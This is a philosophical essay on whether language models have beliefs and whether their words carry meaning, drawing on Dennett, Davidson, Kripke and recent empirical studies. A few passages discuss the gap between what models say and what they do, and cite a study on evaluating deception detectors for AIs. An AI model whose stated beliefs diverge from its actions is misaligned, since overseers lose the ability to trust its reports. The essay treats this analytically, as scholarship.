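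Dennett had already described a simpler case in *Brainstorms* (1978). Two people study a machine that reads punched paper tape. One decides that it extracts square roots, that its program is faulty, and that its reader makes mistakes when somebody tips the machine on its side. The other decides that it detects symmetries in the pattern of holes, and that tipping it is another kind of input. They agree about every movement the machine will make, but not about which movements are errors. Dennett thought the designer's intentions don't settle the question, since anyone who buys the machine and uses it to detect symmetries has a real symmetry detector. But he thought that such radical differences would hardly ever matter in practice when we interpret people. He borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who noted that the longer a coded message is, the less likely it is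 to have two unrelated solutions.

### Beliefs and opinions

Dennett thought that language makes beliefs look more precise than they are. If you ask for some baked beans and the waiter asks how many, you have to name a number, even if you had none in mind. Similarly, when people ask us what we think, we often have to choose a sentence and stand by it. Dennett called this commitment to the truth of a particular sentence an opinion. Beliefs, in his sense, are the states that guide what we do, and other animals have them too.

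A speaker can have an opinion without the matching belief, or the reverse. Suppose that Owen, a cook, has read that a pinch of salt doesn't make water boil sooner. He is convinced, and corrects anyone who says that it does. But when he wants to fill a hot-water bottle in a hurry, he drops some salt into the pan. He has the opinion that salt doesn't help, but he acts on the belief that it does. Owen also steps over a loose kitchen tile every day but has never put into words that it is loose. If a new assistant asked whether anything was wrong with the floor, he might say no. He believes that the tile is loose but has no opinion about it.

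The distinction also affects what we can infer from sincere assent. Under Kripke's disquotation principle, people believe what they sincerely assent to on reflection. For Dennett, assent is direct evidence only of an opinion, so he could say that Pierre has one opinion in French and another in English, and that neither exactly describes what guides his actions. An observer can discover Owen's belief about salt by watching him cook, but has to understand the sentence he defends to know his opinion. This suggests that the evidence thesis is mainly about opinions. Inés's theorem, for instance, looks like an opinion, since she can commit herself to it only by accepting some statement of it.

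In *If you want my opinion* (2007), on the blog The Splintered Mind, Keith Frankish says that opinions can play a central part in conscious reasoning and decisions because of our attitudes towards them. He disagrees with Dennett, who held that opinions show themselves only in speech. Inés's belief about the building inspector supports Frankish. She probably learned the date from a letter or a telephone call, she thinks of it as 4 June, and it is the reason she is working late. If her opinion plays any part in that, some opinions guide action, and an observer has to interpret words to find out what they are.

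### A thermostat, a lookup table and a puppet

A thermostat is a difficult case for Dennett because his strategy works on it. We can predict that it will turn off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough. Dennett was willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, but he noted that they are hardly about anything, since the same device connected to other equipment could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose we give it eyes to see whether people are shivering, enough geography to conclude that it must be somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to choose its own fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. The more we add, the fewer other jobs it could do without internal changes, and the more definitely its states are about heat and this room. Dennett thought there was no "magic moment" at which it would start to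 represent the world.

This is a reasonable account of how beliefs become more definite, but it implies that a thermostat differs from a person only in degree. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett proposes a stricter condition, that attributing beliefs must bring together behavior that no single simpler account explains. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and probably no single chemical explanation covers just these cases. We can explain them together by saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some. One simple mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so attributing beliefs to it adds nothing to the explanation. Chalmers instead uses different words, suggesting that a thermostat may have no beliefs in the ordinary sense but still represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has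 the goal of making it 70.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine to show that intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence. Its programmers list every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one of the two parties talks sensibly throughout. Each time you type a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It sounds like an intelligent person, but it only looks up its replies. Block concludes that two systems could be exactly alike in everything they do and would do, and still differ in intelligence because they process information differently.

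Interpretationists can reply that nobody could build the machine. Suppose it used only 1,000 words and conversations lasted only 100 words. There would be 10³⁰⁰ possible strings. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ made sense, the list would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, and there are only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Dennett stressed that brains are finite and fast, and so must use a far more efficient method. In practice, then, anything that passes his test will have a rich internal organisation. This is a good reason to trust behaviour as evidence of belief. But the constitution thesis is a claim about what belief is, so it must also be right about machines that are merely possible.

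Hanoch Ben-Yami replies differently in *Behaviorism and psychologism*. He agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If he is right, Block has not described two systems that behave alike. An interpretationist can also accept that the machine has beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, emphasise that interpretationism does not require believers to be conscious or intelligent, so one can agree with Block that the machine lacks intelligence and still say it has beliefs. This is consistent, but it implies that a system can have thousands of beliefs without ever inferring one from another.

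Suppose that a human-looking body has no brain and an operator in another building controls it by radio. The puppet complains to the neighbours about the rain and takes an umbrella when it goes out. If we go by its behaviour, the puppet believes that it is raining, but it seems wrong to say that it believes anything. The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke used a similar case, with the controls on Mars.

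The interpretationist can answer that the operator has the beliefs. The operator sees the rain through a camera, which explains why the puppet takes the umbrella. If somebody cuts the radio link, the puppet will fall over, but the operator will still believe that it is raining. The distance between the operator and the puppet isn't important. In Dennett's story "Where Am I?", his brain controls his body by radio from a vat, and it is natural to say that the Dennett in the story still has beliefs.

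This seems the right answer about the puppet, but the interpretationist can give it only by considering where the behaviour comes from, as well as what it is like. A critic can then ask why we shouldn't do the same with Block's machine, whose sensible remarks all came from its programmers. One difference is that the operator is deciding now what the puppet does, while the programmers may have died years ago and never thought about you. This may not be enough to give the machine beliefs of its own.

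### Beliefs as part of the best theory

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend a recent version of the view, which they call objective interpretationism. In a comment on the pauldfr Substack, Goldstein explains it by comparing psychology with geology. Tectonic plates exist if and only if the best geological theory includes them, which depends on whether they help explain what geologists observe. In psychology, on this approach, the data are behaviour, so beliefs and desires exist if and only if the best theory of behaviour includes them. This doesn't require structured representations inside the system. We don't call tectonic plates merely "as if" objects, and Goldstein thinks we shouldn't call beliefs that either.

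The Martians don't undermine this version, because it doesn't depend on whether a particular observer finds the theory useful. But the comparison with plates is questionable. The blog's author replied that we infer that plates exist as things with their own causal powers, which suggests that beliefs would need such powers too. Dennett had an answer to a similar worry. If a restaurant puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window, it will attract more people in New York than in Tokyo, because more passers-by in New York will believe that lunch is free. Changing the sign's colour will make less difference than changing what it means to the people who read it. We normally accept this kind of evidence for a cause, even if we don't know what happens in anyone's brain.

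It is less clear what counts as data. If only behaviour counts, the best theory of Block's machine probably includes beliefs, but if the machine's list counts as well, we can predict every word it prints without mentioning beliefs. Goldstein and Lederman also need to say what we should conclude if two theories of Ella are equally good.

### Quasi-belief

Chalmers avoids the question of whether such states are really beliefs. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he proposes a view called quasi-interpretivism. It takes the interpretationist test for belief and uses it to define a new term:

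- A system has a quasi-belief that p if it is behaviourally interpretable as believing that p, according to an appropriate interpretation scheme.

Roughly, this means that interpreting the system this way makes sense of what it does and helps predict what it will do in many situations. Quasi-desire is defined in the same way. Since these are only definitions, nobody can object that quasi-beliefs are not genuine beliefs. Some of them may be, and people presumably have quasi-beliefs as well as beliefs. We can still use the new terms to explain behaviour. If a system quasi-desires to give the most helpful answer and quasi-believes that a certain answer is the most helpful, we can expect it to give that answer. But the definition requires an appropriate interpretation scheme, so the problem of choosing between schemes remains.

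Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that we will eventually have to decide whether a language model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. He adds that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned users' remarks into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its users, though he feels that ELIZA differs from a language model in more than degree. Chalmers could agree with both points, since he meant only to postpone the question about genuine belief, but the ELIZA example shows how little a system needs to have a quasi-desire.

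DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (2026), criticises both interpretationism and Chalmers's substitute for it. He argues that interpretationism ascribes too many mental states. We can explain a robot vacuum cleaner's movements by saying that it wants to look for dust, but he thinks it doesn't really want to. Words like "belief" suggest the psychology of living things, and philosophers disagree about what these words mean even when applied to people. Quasi-beliefs avoid that suggestion, but DeVita thinks that explanations using them are "psychological in name only". A system might have rich internal states unlike any that humans have, and someone who spoke only of quasi-beliefs could overlook them.

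The over-ascription objection will not persuade interpretationists, who deny that "belief" implies anything about a system's inner workings. It is stronger as a warning about how other people will understand the word. The objection that quasi-beliefs are hollow is fair if someone offers them as a complete explanation, but Chalmers's definition is compatible with also studying the system's inner workings.

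DeVita proposes describing an AI system with what he calls cognitive graphs, which show how it gets from a query, through the information it has stored, to an output. A state like knowledge produces a single true answer. A state like belief adds a degree of certainty between 0 and 1, and a state like desire ranks the possible answers by how well they serve a goal. He grants that the graphs may agree with descriptions in terms of quasi-beliefs. They also still require interpretation. In his main example, someone asks a model what colour the sky is, and the graph represents its answer as the proposition that the sky is blue. To draw that graph, we must already have decided what "blue" means when the model prints it.

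## Whether a language model's words mean anything

A person's sincere assent to a sentence is evidence that she believes it only if her words mean something. If a parrot squawks "yes" when someone asks whether the sky is blue, we learn nothing about what the parrot thinks of the sky. Similarly, if a language model's sentences mean nothing in its use, its assent to "the sky is blue" is no evidence that it believes this, however consistent its answers are.

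Many philosophers would take the questions in the opposite order. On Lewis's account, words get their meanings from what speakers believe and want, so we would have to find out whether a model has intentions before we could say that its words mean anything. We could not rely on the model's own statements to find this out. Even Davidson's interpreter, who works out a speaker's beliefs and meanings together, needs evidence that connects words with things, and when Davidson wrote about machines he asked whether a typed conversation could provide any.

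### Davidson on Turing's test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a woman and a computer, unseen, and tries to tell which is which. The more often interrogators mistake the computer for the woman, the better the computer does. In *Turing's Test*, Davidson remarked that even a pebble wired up to give no answers might score quite well, because an interrogator could take it for an uncooperative woman. He therefore dropped the competition and imagined an interrogator who talks to a single object and has to decide whether it is thinking.

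Suppose a machine gives an interrogator coherent answers in good English that seem to show knowledge of the world. Davidson agreed that such answers could not be an accident and must depend on somebody's knowledge of English and of the world. But that knowledge might be the programmer's. The programmer may have known what "dog" refers to but given the machine only rules for relating words to other words. The interrogator would then be right that the sentences have a meaning, but wrong that the machine means anything by them.

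Davidson thought Turing's interrogator needed to see how the machine's words were connected with things around it. He did not object to Turing's reliance on outward behaviour. When a stranger sends us a letter, we don't need to see these connections, because we know that the writer is a person and presumably learned "dog" in the usual way, from people talking about dogs.

He then imagined giving the machine sensors and letting the interrogator watch it respond to the world. It would print "That's a dog" when someone asked about a dog in front of it, and would use its other words just as the interrogator does. Davidson thought that even this might not be enough to show that the machine's words mean anything, because what a word means also depends on how its user acquired it. He adapted an example of Putnam's in which a speaker has never encountered a dog but has encountered "cogs", which look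 exactly like dogs. When this speaker first sees a dog and says "That's a dog", he is wrong, because his word "dog" applies to cogs. A machine whose makers installed the right response has encountered neither dogs nor cogs, and Davidson saw no reason to think that its word means anything.

He still thought a machine could think if it had learned from causal contact with the world and was enough like a person for people to interpret it. It would also need a great deal of background knowledge. A computer may store the departure time of a Tuesday flight from Turin to London, but it doesn't know when the flight leaves unless it knows what a flight is, where Turin is and that Tuesday is a day of the week.

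Language models come much closer to having this background than the computers Davidson knew. They also don't fit his picture of a programmer who supplies the meanings, since they learned to use words like "dog" from text, not from rules someone wrote. It is less clear whether learning from text counts as the right kind of history. Davidson sometimes required only that a thought about squid should "somehow" trace back to squid, and a model's use of "squid" does so through the people who wrote about them. But he also held that understanding a language requires many connections between its words and one's own experience. Akoğlan (2024), in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing*, argues that even sophisticated language models do not meet Davidson's objection, because he regarded thought as essentially social and communicative. This seems the natural way to apply Davidson to a model that has processed only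 text, though a model that also takes in images or controls a robot is a harder case.

### Triangulation and Swampman

Davidson's view that a perceptual belief is about its typical cause leaves open which cause that is. When someone sees a lion, the lion reflects light, the light stimulates the eye and nerves fire. Davidson used triangulation to explain why the resulting belief is about the lion and not the light or the nerves. Two people who can see each other both spot a lion and hide behind trees. Each sees the other's reaction as well as the lion and learns to connect the two, so later one may hide just because the other does. The lion is the nearest cause their reactions share, because different light enters each person's eyes and different nerves fire.

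The second person also makes error possible. If a tree partly hides the lion and one of them reacts as he normally does to a gazelle, his reaction no longer matches the other's. Davidson thought such a situation was necessary for having concepts but not sufficient, since a thinker also needs a network of related concepts. For example, a learner who calls a bull a cow may be misapplying the concept of a cow or correctly applying a wider one. We can't tell which until we know what else she says, perhaps about udders.

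When a user and a chatbot discuss lions, there is usually no lion present. The two respond to each other, but the nearest thing they both respond to is the text, so by Davidson's standard the chatbot's words might be about text or about nothing. An agent that edits a spreadsheet while a colleague looks at it comes closer to meeting that standard, because both can respond to a wrong total and to each other's corrections. Triangulation would therefore give such an agent thoughts about spreadsheets more readily than about lions. Ludwig's doubt about common causes still applies, since the agent and the colleague are also both responding to the electrical state of a computer's memory.

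In his best-known example, from *Knowing One's Own Mind*, Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, goes to Davidson's house, seems to recognise his friends, greets them in what sounds like English and appears to write articles on radical interpretation, and nobody can tell the difference. But Davidson held that Swampman can't recognise anyone, because it has never met anyone, and can't mean house by "house", because it never learned the word. He concluded that it has no thoughts. His reason was its lack of a past, not its strange origin, so presumably it could start to acquire thoughts as it got to know people.

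Many philosophers find this conclusion incredible. If Swampman sees rain on its first morning and picks up an umbrella, we can explain this just as we would have explained Davidson doing it, and Dennett's test would immediately count Swampman as a believer. Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, argues that missing causal connections may deprive a thinker of certain concepts but not of thought. A brain that has always been in a vat can't think about Socrates or water, he says, but it can dream and do mathematics. It can even have the concept of a leg, because that only requires knowing what legs do. If an exact duplicate of Einstein's brain came into existence in a vat, it would be odd to call that brain stupid.

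Kuczynski's argument is a persuasive objection to inferring from Swampman's lack of certain concepts that it has no thoughts. We readily agree that a brain in a vat could dream partly because it is a brain like ours, so the argument does not show that a language model thinks. But it suggests that some of a model's words, such as "prime number", might mean the same for the model as for us even if others, such as "dog", do not.

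A language model's use of "dog" fits dogs because people who had met dogs wrote about them and developers trained the model on that writing. Swampman has no such history, so his use of the word fits dogs only by coincidence.

### The argument from intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that this kind of history is enough. Their argument has two premises:

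1. What someone or something writes has a literal meaning only if the writer has certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models do not have these attitudes.
3. So what language models write has no literal meaning.

They begin their defence of the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Sita sees an object in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they assume she is talking about one. Yet most people would judge that what she said is false. If the surroundings or her listeners had determined what "bat" meant, her statement would have been true.

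Pronouns work in a similar way. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" seems to refer to Maya, but if Sita can see that far only with her red glasses on, "she" may well refer to Sita. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that if a model produced these sentences without intending either reading, there would be no fact about who was wearing the glasses.

They then extend the point to all words. Any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, so something about the speaker has to connect her with one set of conventions. When Sita says there is something in the boot, she may mean a shoe if she is speaking Canadian English, or part of a car if she is speaking British English. It is enough that she has concepts corresponding to her words and that her thought about the boot explains why she says what she does. She doesn't have to think about conventions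 when she speaks, and her beliefs about words may be implicit, much like the tacit knowledge Evans described.

In support of the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye make several claims about how models work:

- Tokens often fail to match words or other units of meaning.
- A model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the text is about cricket or caves.
- The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so nothing in it indicates that its data are language.
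- Developers train models to predict tokens, so any beliefs the models had would be about tokens.
- Programs choose tokens partly at random, so a model may give conflicting answers to the same question. A person who tells you how to get to New York University starts with a belief about the route and then chooses words that express it.

These claims do not establish the premise. Later layers adjust the vector for "bat" to its context, as they do with "bank", so a model's internal states can distinguish the animal from the piece of sports equipment. Speech doesn't reach Sita's ears divided into words either, and nothing in a nerve impulse shows whether it came from her eye or her ear. The claim that a model could have beliefs only about tokens looks like another case of the redescription fallacy.

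The point about randomness is stronger, because a model that often gives incompatible answers to a question can hardly be expressing a settled belief. But how often this happens varies, and a random choice between "sofa" and "couch" does not change a sentence's meaning. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model has internal states that play the same role as Sita's concepts.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also explain why model outputs seem meaningful. If an ant's trail happened to spell out "A bat is stuck in the window", we would read it as English, in effect pretending that a competent speaker had written it. They call the result ersatz meaning. When a model outputs "A bat is a mammal that can fly", we assume that "bat" stands for the animal because this makes the answer relevant, and we may learn something true.

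On this view, awkwardly, a chatbot's sentences can't be literally false, because they have no literal meaning. If a chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the safe dose, we can say only that its answer is false on the reading that the patient pretends is right. The comparison with the ant also leaves out an important difference. The ant's trail forms a sentence by chance, and its next trail almost certainly won't, but a chatbot can answer question after question about bats.

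### Meaning that comes from other people

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words can refer to things because of how other people have used those words. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In fact, Gödel proved it. When Lucy repeats the claim to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, even though her only belief about him is wrong and she couldn't pick him out. The name she uses refers to Peano because she got it from a community that uses it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think models can be in the same position, because models learn from words with "particular histories of meaningful use".

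Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that deferring to other people also requires an intention. They cite Kripke's remark that if he hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark, he is not using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated this reply. They think the intention required would be at most a general one to be part of a linguistic community, and that there is no clear argument either way about whether a model could have it. Perhaps no intention is necessary. Kripke has to decide something to break the name's connection with the emperor, and a model that keeps using "Napoleon" in sentences about Austerlitz has made no such decision.

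Membership of a community explains the meaning of names like "Peano" better than it explains the meaning of "bat", because the community has given "bat" several meanings and something has to select one. The rest of the conversation might select it. Sita's case shows that a speaker's intention can override the context, but the context could still settle the meaning when there is no such intention.

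Kripke described chains of communication in which each speaker picks up a name from an earlier speaker. Steffen Koch argues that such chains connect the names in a model's answers to the people and things that the writers of its training text intended to refer to. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler denies that a model's uses of names belong to these chains, but holds that the model's sentences can still be meaningful, and true or false, because of its designers' intentions.

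Lederman and Mahowald discuss a similar idea, that a device's output can get its meaning from what its maker intended. A precise thermometer may show a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, and its reading can still be meaningful because its maker intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. But two teams might build the same language model, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are. Lederman and Mahowald think it would be odd if only the chatbot produced meaningful text. Someone who agrees with Wheeler could accept that difference, since a column of liquid that rises in the heat doesn't give a reading unless somebody has made it into a thermometer.

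Lederman and Mahowald also show how a model's sentences might inherit meaning even if the model has no intentions. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a photocopier and the machine copies it, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. A program that copied single words at random from a library would also print names that refer. But if it happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would have no more meaning than marks the wind makes in sand, because the words came together by chance.

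A language model's sentences are intelligible because its training text was intelligible, so they are not flukes in this sense. If developers had trained the model on gibberish, it would have produced gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald think this dependence can give even a completely new sentence an inherited meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model responds only to the statistics of its training text. They imagine a language, English*, with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the statistics were the same, a model trained on English* would end up with the same weights and produce the same sentences. But people who spoke English* would still understand the training text, so this example doesn't test what would happen if no one could understand it. A photocopier would also make the same copy of a page whether the page was in English or English*, yet Hattiangadi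 and Schoubye accept that photocopies normally mean what the originals mean.

### A new name for a new thing

It is harder to see how a name that a model has just invented could inherit its meaning. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name and give facts about the person without saying who it was. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although nobody had used it for him in the training text.

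In a stronger example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and then describes the picture using those names. Suppose it draws a cottage and calls the chimney "Dorvik". Nobody could have referred to this chimney before the model drew it, so the name can't have got its reference from the training text.

Lederman and Mahowald consider whether other people's intentions could explain how the new name refers. The intentions of the people who rated answers during post-training probably can't, because a base model, which has had no post-training, could probably also do the task. The user's intention that the name refer to whatever the model chooses doesn't seem necessary, because a program that printed random prompts might produce the same request by chance, and the name in the model's reply would still seem to refer. If a reader's interpretation were enough to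 supply a meaning, too many things would count as meaningful. If frogs evolved to croak something that sounded like "rain" only on nights before it rained, people could use the croak to forecast the weather, but it would not be an English word.

If a model has intentions, its introduction of new names is simple to explain. On Kripke's account, people introduce a name by intending to use it for a particular thing, and a model could do the same. Interpretationism allows a model to have such intentions without requiring anything special inside it. Lederman and Mahowald therefore take new names as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

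Hattiangadi and Schoubye could agree that a new name needs an intention but conclude that "Dorvik" refers to nothing, because models have no intentions. The example can't settle this disagreement, because Lederman and Mahowald start from the impression that the name does refer. They have some sympathy for a compromise on which most of a model's words inherit their meanings but its new names mean nothing.

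The new name might also get its meaning from old words. If "the chimney of this cottage" has an inherited meaning, then "Dorvik is the chimney of this cottage" specifies what "Dorvik" stands for, whether or not the model intended anything. The description of Marion Starlight identifies Robespierre in much the same way. But giving something a name is an act, and sentences with inherited meanings don't always perform the acts they describe. For example, a photocopy of a baptismal certificate doesn't baptise anyone. Computer games that name villages at random avoid this problem because their designers decided in advance that each village would have whatever name the game generated. The developers of a language model made no such decision about chimneys, though Wheeler might say that they had a more general intention that covers this case.

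The interpretationist's explanation looks circular. We would normally ascribe the intention by reading the model's sentence as English, but whether its sentences mean anything is the point in dispute. An interpreter can instead follow Davidson and judge meanings and intentions together, by how well the whole interpretation fits. The interpreter can also predict more than further sentences. If we ask the model to make Dorvik taller, and it adds characters to the top of the chimney and leaves the door alone, this supports the hypothesis that it uses the name for the chimney.

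The argument is therefore reasonable for someone who already accepts interpretationism. It is weaker for a representationalist, who can agree that the model tracks which characters go with "Dorvik" but question whether this amounts to intending anything.

### The octopus and the French newspaper

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying in that islander's place.

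The octopus manages small talk well. When the remaining islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can praise the idea without being found out. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would be unable to help, because it had learned which words go together but not what any of them were about.

This prediction has not held up for language models, since current ones can give sensible advice about bears and explain how to build a catapult. Developers have trained them on far more text than two islanders could produce, and often on images too. Bender and Koller also argued that, in principle, a system could not learn meaning from text alone, where meaning is defined in terms of what speakers intend to communicate. Good answers do not refute that argument. Mandelkern and Linzen would reply that the messages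 on the cable came from people who had seen coconuts, so the octopus's word could refer to coconuts, just as Lucy's word refers to Peano.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that something can have a psychology without speaking meaningfully. Someone who has learned to pronounce French but doesn't understand it could read a French newspaper article aloud. She might mean nothing by the sounds, but she would still have beliefs and desires, such as a desire to pronounce the words properly. The octopus in Bender and Koller's own story also has a psychology, since it cuts the cable out of loneliness. So showing that a language model's words mean nothing would not show that it has no beliefs.

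The woman with the newspaper can tell us in English that she doesn't know what the article says, but a model whose words meant nothing in any language could not tell us anything. We would have to look for its beliefs in what it did with its tools or in what happened inside it.

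## Ascribing beliefs to language models from what they say and do

Davidson's interpreter could tell that Kurt held "Es regnet" true because he asserted it, or nodded when somebody else did. If she knew no English and had to interpret a language model instead, she could send it any text or photograph and watch what it did with its tools. If it printed "It is raining" whenever she sent a picture of rain, she could begin much as she did with Kurt. In practice, the people who study these models already know English and assume that the models' words mean what they meant in the training text. They can therefore skip most of the interpreter's work, but they still have to find out which sentences a model holds true, without gestures such as nodding to help them.

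### Signs of holding a sentence true

A model's unprompted assertions are the closest match to Kurt's utterances. A model drafting a letter may mention that a bank branch opens on Saturdays, although nobody asked. But the same model will write the opposite in a short story if the plot requires it, and a base model will continue a flat-earth pamphlet as readily as an astronomy textbook. The interpreter therefore has to judge almost every time whether a model is asserting what it writes, whereas she only occasionally had to judge whether Kurt was reciting a poem.

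She could instead follow a sentence with "True or false?" and look at the probability the model gives to "true" as the next token. The random choice of tokens doesn't affect this number. But the number is the probability of a word, which need not match any degree of confidence in the sentence. If the last nine answers in a quiz were all "true", the model may give "true" a high probability for the tenth, whatever the sentence says. The interpreter also has to know that "true" is a sign of assent, as Quine's linguist had to find out that "Evet" means yes.

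Asking the same question in different words helps to remove such accidents, so the MASK benchmark checks that a model's answer stays the same before counting it as a belief. But nobody can tell that two questions are rewordings without knowing what they mean, so a radical interpreter could use this test only late in her work. A model that is pretending may also answer consistently.

Stalnaker and Marcus would look at what the model does. An action shows a belief only to someone who knows what the agent wants, so the interpreter again has two unknowns, the belief and the desire. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out a further problem. We can sometimes catch a person doing something that makes sense only if what she told us was false. In an ordinary chat, a model only produces more sentences, so if two of them conflict, no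 action shows which one it believes.

### A trip to the bank

Suppose that Priya asks an assistant to plan her week and fit in a trip to the bank. The assistant can edit her calendar, and the signs conflict:

- In its summary of the week, it remarks, unasked, that the branch is open on Saturday.
- After "The branch is open on Saturday. True or false?", it gives "false" a probability of 0.8.
- Across ten wordings of the question, it answers eight times that the branch is closed.
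- It enters the trip in her calendar for Saturday.

If the assistant believes that the branch is open, we can explain the remark and the calendar entry, but we have to treat most of its answers as mistakes. If it believes that the branch is closed, the answers make sense, but we need another explanation for the calendar entry. Perhaps Priya said she was busy on weekdays, and the assistant cares more about following her instructions than about whether the trip succeeds. The remark in the summary may just be what people usually write next to a calendar entry.

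An interpreter can test this by telling the assistant that Priya is free all week. If it moves the trip to Friday, it probably believed that the branch was closed on Saturday. If it doesn't move the trip but keeps saying that the branch is closed, no single belief fits everything it does. Dennett's distinction between beliefs and opinions would then help, as it did with Owen, who denied that salt makes water boil sooner but reached for the salt. We could say that the assistant has the opinion that the branch is closed but plans as if it were open. An interpretationist can accept that as a full description, but a representationalist will still ask whether the assistant has information about the branch that it fails to use in planning.

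### Comparing what models say with what they choose

A language model's actions sometimes conflict with what it says. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a small model, gpt-oss-20b, move through a maze drawn in text, where it had to fetch a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. They describe three cases in which the model moved into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

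They also measured the mismatch over 3,194 decisions. They estimated the model's belief about its position from its internal activity, and inferred how much it valued each position from its choices. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best available move, given that estimated belief, minus the expected value of the move the model made. It averaged 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. The model's position was harder to read from its activity after reasoning, so reasoning did not sharpen the belief.

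These figures depend on Okcu and colleagues having inferred the model's values correctly, and there is reason to doubt that they did. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, while random guessing among four moves would get about 25%. Part of the gap may therefore come from mistakes about the model's values.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, avoid this problem with a test that doesn't require them to know a model's aims. They asked models how likely a patient was to have a certain condition, and in a separate conversation asked them to decide what to do. Suppose a model gives every patient in a group a 30% chance of being ill, but mostly treats the ones who turn out to be ill. Its decisions then contain information about who is ill that its stated probabilities don't, so those probabilities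 can't be everything it believes about the patients. This holds whatever the model's aims are, as long as they depend only on what it does and whether the patient is ill.

An agent that picked its probabilities and actions at random would pass this test, so Yamin and colleagues also require that an agent's choices shift systematically as its stated probability rises. In four medical settings, the models' decisions revealed more than their stated probabilities, but the discrepancies were small for the strongest models.

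Smolin and Wilder's method resembles Davidson's later one because it infers a degree of belief from a whole pattern of answers and choices. They gave nine models up to 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Each case had 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision.

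Some of the prompts posed the same decision problem in different words. One was an instruction to act if the probability of an event was above a third. Another described missing a real case as twice as bad as a false alarm. Another offered a bet that would gain two points if the event happened and lose one if it didn't. If p is the probability of the event, the bet has an expected value of 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, which is above zero when p is above a third. An agent that maximizes expected points should therefore give the same answer to all three prompts. An agent that puts the probability at 60% and turns down the bet gives up an expected 0.8 points.

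Weaker models often had a higher probability threshold when the decision was a bet, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest models. For the more capable models, a single number for each case, inferred from the probability questions, predicted the decisions well. It correctly ranked two cases with different results roughly 80% to 95% of the time. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

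This is good evidence that asking a strong model what it thinks often reveals what it will do. But the evidence comes from single decisions about yes-or-no questions, and a model might be less coherent over a week of managing someone's calendar. Nor does it rule out the doubts of Arka Pal and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that models' stated confidence did not align with their actions. The findings may differ partly because the researchers tested different models, since Smolin and Wilder found that more capable models are more coherent.

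### The network, the character and the conversation

So far the believer has been "the model", but that phrase can refer to several things. The same trained network may be running thousands of conversations at once. One user might tell it that her branch has closed for good while another tells it that his has just opened. If the network believed whatever it accepted in each conversation, it would believe a vast number of unrelated and often conflicting things about people it could not connect with each other.

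Smolin and Wilder measured how much conversations differ. They had two models produce five separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers depended on the preceding line of reasoning. Answers from one conversation still helped to predict decisions in another, as we would expect if the network supplies beliefs that both conversations share. It therefore makes sense to attribute a belief about the capital of France to the network, and a belief about who the werewolf is to a particular conversation.

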